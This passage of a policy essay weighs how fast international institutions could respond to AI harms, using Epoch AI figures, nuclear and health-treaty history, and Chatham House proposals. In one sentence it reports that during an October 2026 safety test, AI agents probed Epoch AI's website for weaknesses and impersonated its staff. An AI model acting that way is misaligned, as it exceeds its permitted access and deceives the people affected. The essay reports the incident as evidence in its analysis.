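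Some of the fall may come from how researchers measure it. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI notes that such models do especially well on standard tests but seem more likely to fail on other tasks. It also expects that models below some minimum size will lack strong general abilities, however well developers train them.

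The index has a similar weakness, in that a model can gain many points before an employer, or an attacker, can rely on it for a whole job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, not even the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Physical limits could slow progress too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity takes about two years to build.

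Extrapolation can also underestimate progress. Extending the earlier trend of 6 points a year would have given a top score of about 144 in June 2026, but the best model that month scored 162. If METR's finding applies beyond Anthropic, a constant 14 points a year could also be too low.

### Whether harm will come as fast as capability

For public safety, how quickly laws arrive relative to harm matters more than how quickly they arrive relative to new AI capabilities. Arguments that institutions will be too slow usually focus on capabilities. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) lists speed first among its reasons for an international agency, correctly noting that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate or regulators can hire staff.

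So far, the most visible kind of harm from AI has not grown as fast as AI's capabilities. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about hacking and similar incidents in June 2026, around the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and again in September. They detected no increase, although models had become much better at breaking into networks. Companies restrict their strongest models, defenders use AI too, and criminals take time to change their methods.

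But three months is a short period, and a poll of individuals would miss an attack on a government agency or a power company. Polls are also a poor way to detect rare disasters. A survey of people living near nuclear plants in 1985, the year before Chernobyl, would have found almost nobody harmed by a reactor accident. Misbehaving agents are already causing smaller problems. In October 2026, during a safety test by an outside company, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they did not reach private data.

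Governments have time to act if there is a gap between a new ability and widespread harm, but the available estimate for cyberattacks suggests that this gap may be short. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in hacking ability by only six to seven months. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests or switch the model off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

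If a closed model caused the imagined shock of January 2027, open-weight models would probably reach the same ability in July or August. A rule on who may release such models would have to be working by then. At the pace of the historical responses, only the equivalents of resolution 1373 and the first Chernobyl convention would be in force, and governments would still be discussing the equivalent of airport audits.

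Governments do not always use the time they have, either. They established no international control of nuclear weapons in the seven years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb test in 1945, although scientists already understood that a bomb was possible in theory. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which examine this period. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret, and one of the studies concludes that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

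### Faster routes than a worldwide treaty

Most of the delays in the table come from agreements among dozens of states. An agreement on frontier AI may not need that many, because the United States and China host most of the leading developers. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in eight months, and the ban on most nuclear tests took effect in just under a year. On that schedule, a US–Chinese agreement prompted by a shock in January 2027 could be in force by December.

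The history that Hatz reviews suggests that two governments may agree no faster than 190 if the leading AI power thinks it can stay ahead, or if the other suspects that a deal would keep it behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, in one researcher's view because it would have preserved the American lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, and the same researcher thinks it became possible only after both powers were vulnerable to each other's weapons.

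A bilateral deal also covers only two countries. In 1963, that would have included most of the world's nuclear weapons, but it would not stop someone in a third country from misusing a downloaded AI model.

National rules can come even sooner. American states and the European Union already regulate frontier developers, and Chesterman reports that cybersecurity worries led the Trump administration to arrange government checks of frontier models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the tests are secret. The US government can also control the supply of advanced chips. Large data centres take so long to build that officials can foresee much of the computing power that will be available in 2028. Epoch AI already lists one that Meta expects to expand to the equivalent of 3.7 million high-end chips by January 2028.

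But a government can remove such rules as quickly as it makes them. Chesterman recounts that the Biden administration restricted exports of certain AI models in January 2025, and that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Regulators are also short of resources. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Britain gave its AI institute £100 million for two years, less than a major AI company spends in a week. National law therefore makes it more likely that some rules will be in place when a shock comes, but it gives other countries little assurance that those rules will last.

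### Whether AI could speed up the negotiations

AI makes institutional delays more worrying, but it might also shorten them. A model can compare hundreds of proposed amendments, translate drafts overnight and find contradictions between a new text and existing treaties. Specialists in other fields have adopted AI quickly. The share of mathematics papers posted online whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI.

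But drafting was seldom the slowest part. Experts spent 25 days writing the Chernobyl conventions, about a sixth of the five months between the accident and adoption. If AI had written both conventions in an afternoon, governments would still have needed more than four months. AI would have helped more with the health regulations before SARS, when WHO's staff spent years on technical questions such as which symptoms countries should report. It could do little to speed up a parliament that doesn't see ratification as urgent, or to settle a dispute like the one over sharing vaccines, in which each side already understands the other's position.

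AI may be able to save more time in application, where the longest delays occurred. It could help inspectors read company records or satellite images, and Chesterman notes that researchers have already proposed using it to monitor compliance with arms control and environmental law. But AI is also used to develop AI, and that use seems to be growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month.

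### Preparing for a crisis or acting before one

People who agree that normal diplomacy is too slow still disagree about what to do. In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rivalry and the power of private companies make binding agreement close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could create "a narrow opening" in which governments accept what they had refused before. They say governments should prepare in advance because the opening closes when attention moves on or another crisis begins. They also say explicitly that crises are not desirable.

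Chatham House's recommendations focus on reducing what governments would have to do after the shock. Governments would draft treaties in advance, settling their scope, main duties and methods of enforcement. The drafts would consist of separate modules, so that negotiators could pick those that fit the disaster. Governments would also agree on "red lines" that trigger certain measures automatically, and give national AI institutes a formal role in emergencies.

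Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, greenhouse gases that had replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States had led work on a draft that was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The example only partly supports the advice. The finished draft saved time at the end but went unused for years. Kigali also amended a treaty that already bound almost every country, and no such treaty exists for AI.

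Chesterman and Hall, who both worked with the UN's advisory body on AI, argue that if the world waits for a crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed". They propose that a coalition of willing states start an agency now. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and reporting incidents, and help governments regulate, but it would not license every model. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not let either prevent the agency from starting.

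Part of the objection to this plan comes from Chesterman's own review essay, published three months later, which states that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Chesterman mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action, but governments adopted it after the discovery of the ozone hole. The two positions are compatible if the joint article describes what governments should do and the essay describes what they usually do. A modest agency might also be possible without a crisis, since creating it would be a much smaller change than creating the United Nations. But it would have no authority over the companies whose models worried people most unless those companies' home governments joined.

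Waiting for a crisis is a serious risk because the first one could do irreversible harm and could be over before any government met. WannaCry spread around the world in a day, and a researcher stopped it that evening by buying a web domain. Even a response as fast as resolution 1373, which took 17 days, would have been too late to do anything except prevent the next attack. Chatham House agrees that talks among many states are too slow for an emergency. It wants developers to build in ways of shutting models down, because it thinks binding global rules on this are decades away.

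The opening a crisis creates may also lead nowhere. Chatham House says crises guarantee neither progress nor good rules, and the nuclear literature that Hatz reviews supports this. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered proposals for international control that would normally have looked naive, but the boldest ones failed. That opening lasted about seven years, so a shortage of time was not the main obstacle.

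Other periods of political attention have been shorter. After severe epidemics, the extra money that wealthy countries gave to WHO faded within about two years. If political attention to an AI disaster in January 2027 lasted equally long, it would fade in early 2029, just before governments would adopt a text if they took as long as they did after SARS or with Basel III. Drafts prepared beforehand could let governments adopt a text before attention faded, even if the drafts saved only a few months.

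Acting early also risks targeting the wrong dangers. Chesterman cites the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980: a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its dangers, and by the time they know more, controlling it is much more expensive. A treaty written in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots and overlooked agents that break into computer networks. This risk would be smaller if governments could update the agreement quickly, as they now do with the shipping conventions.

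Both sides want governments to start drafting now, and they disagree mainly about whether to adopt anything before a disaster. But drafting can also be slow. The IAEA's guidelines on accident warnings took almost three years from the first request. A similar effort that began in January 2027 would finish around December 2029. That would be well before Erdil's median, barely in time for Patel's prediction about experts in every field, and two years too late for the AI Futures Project's forecast.
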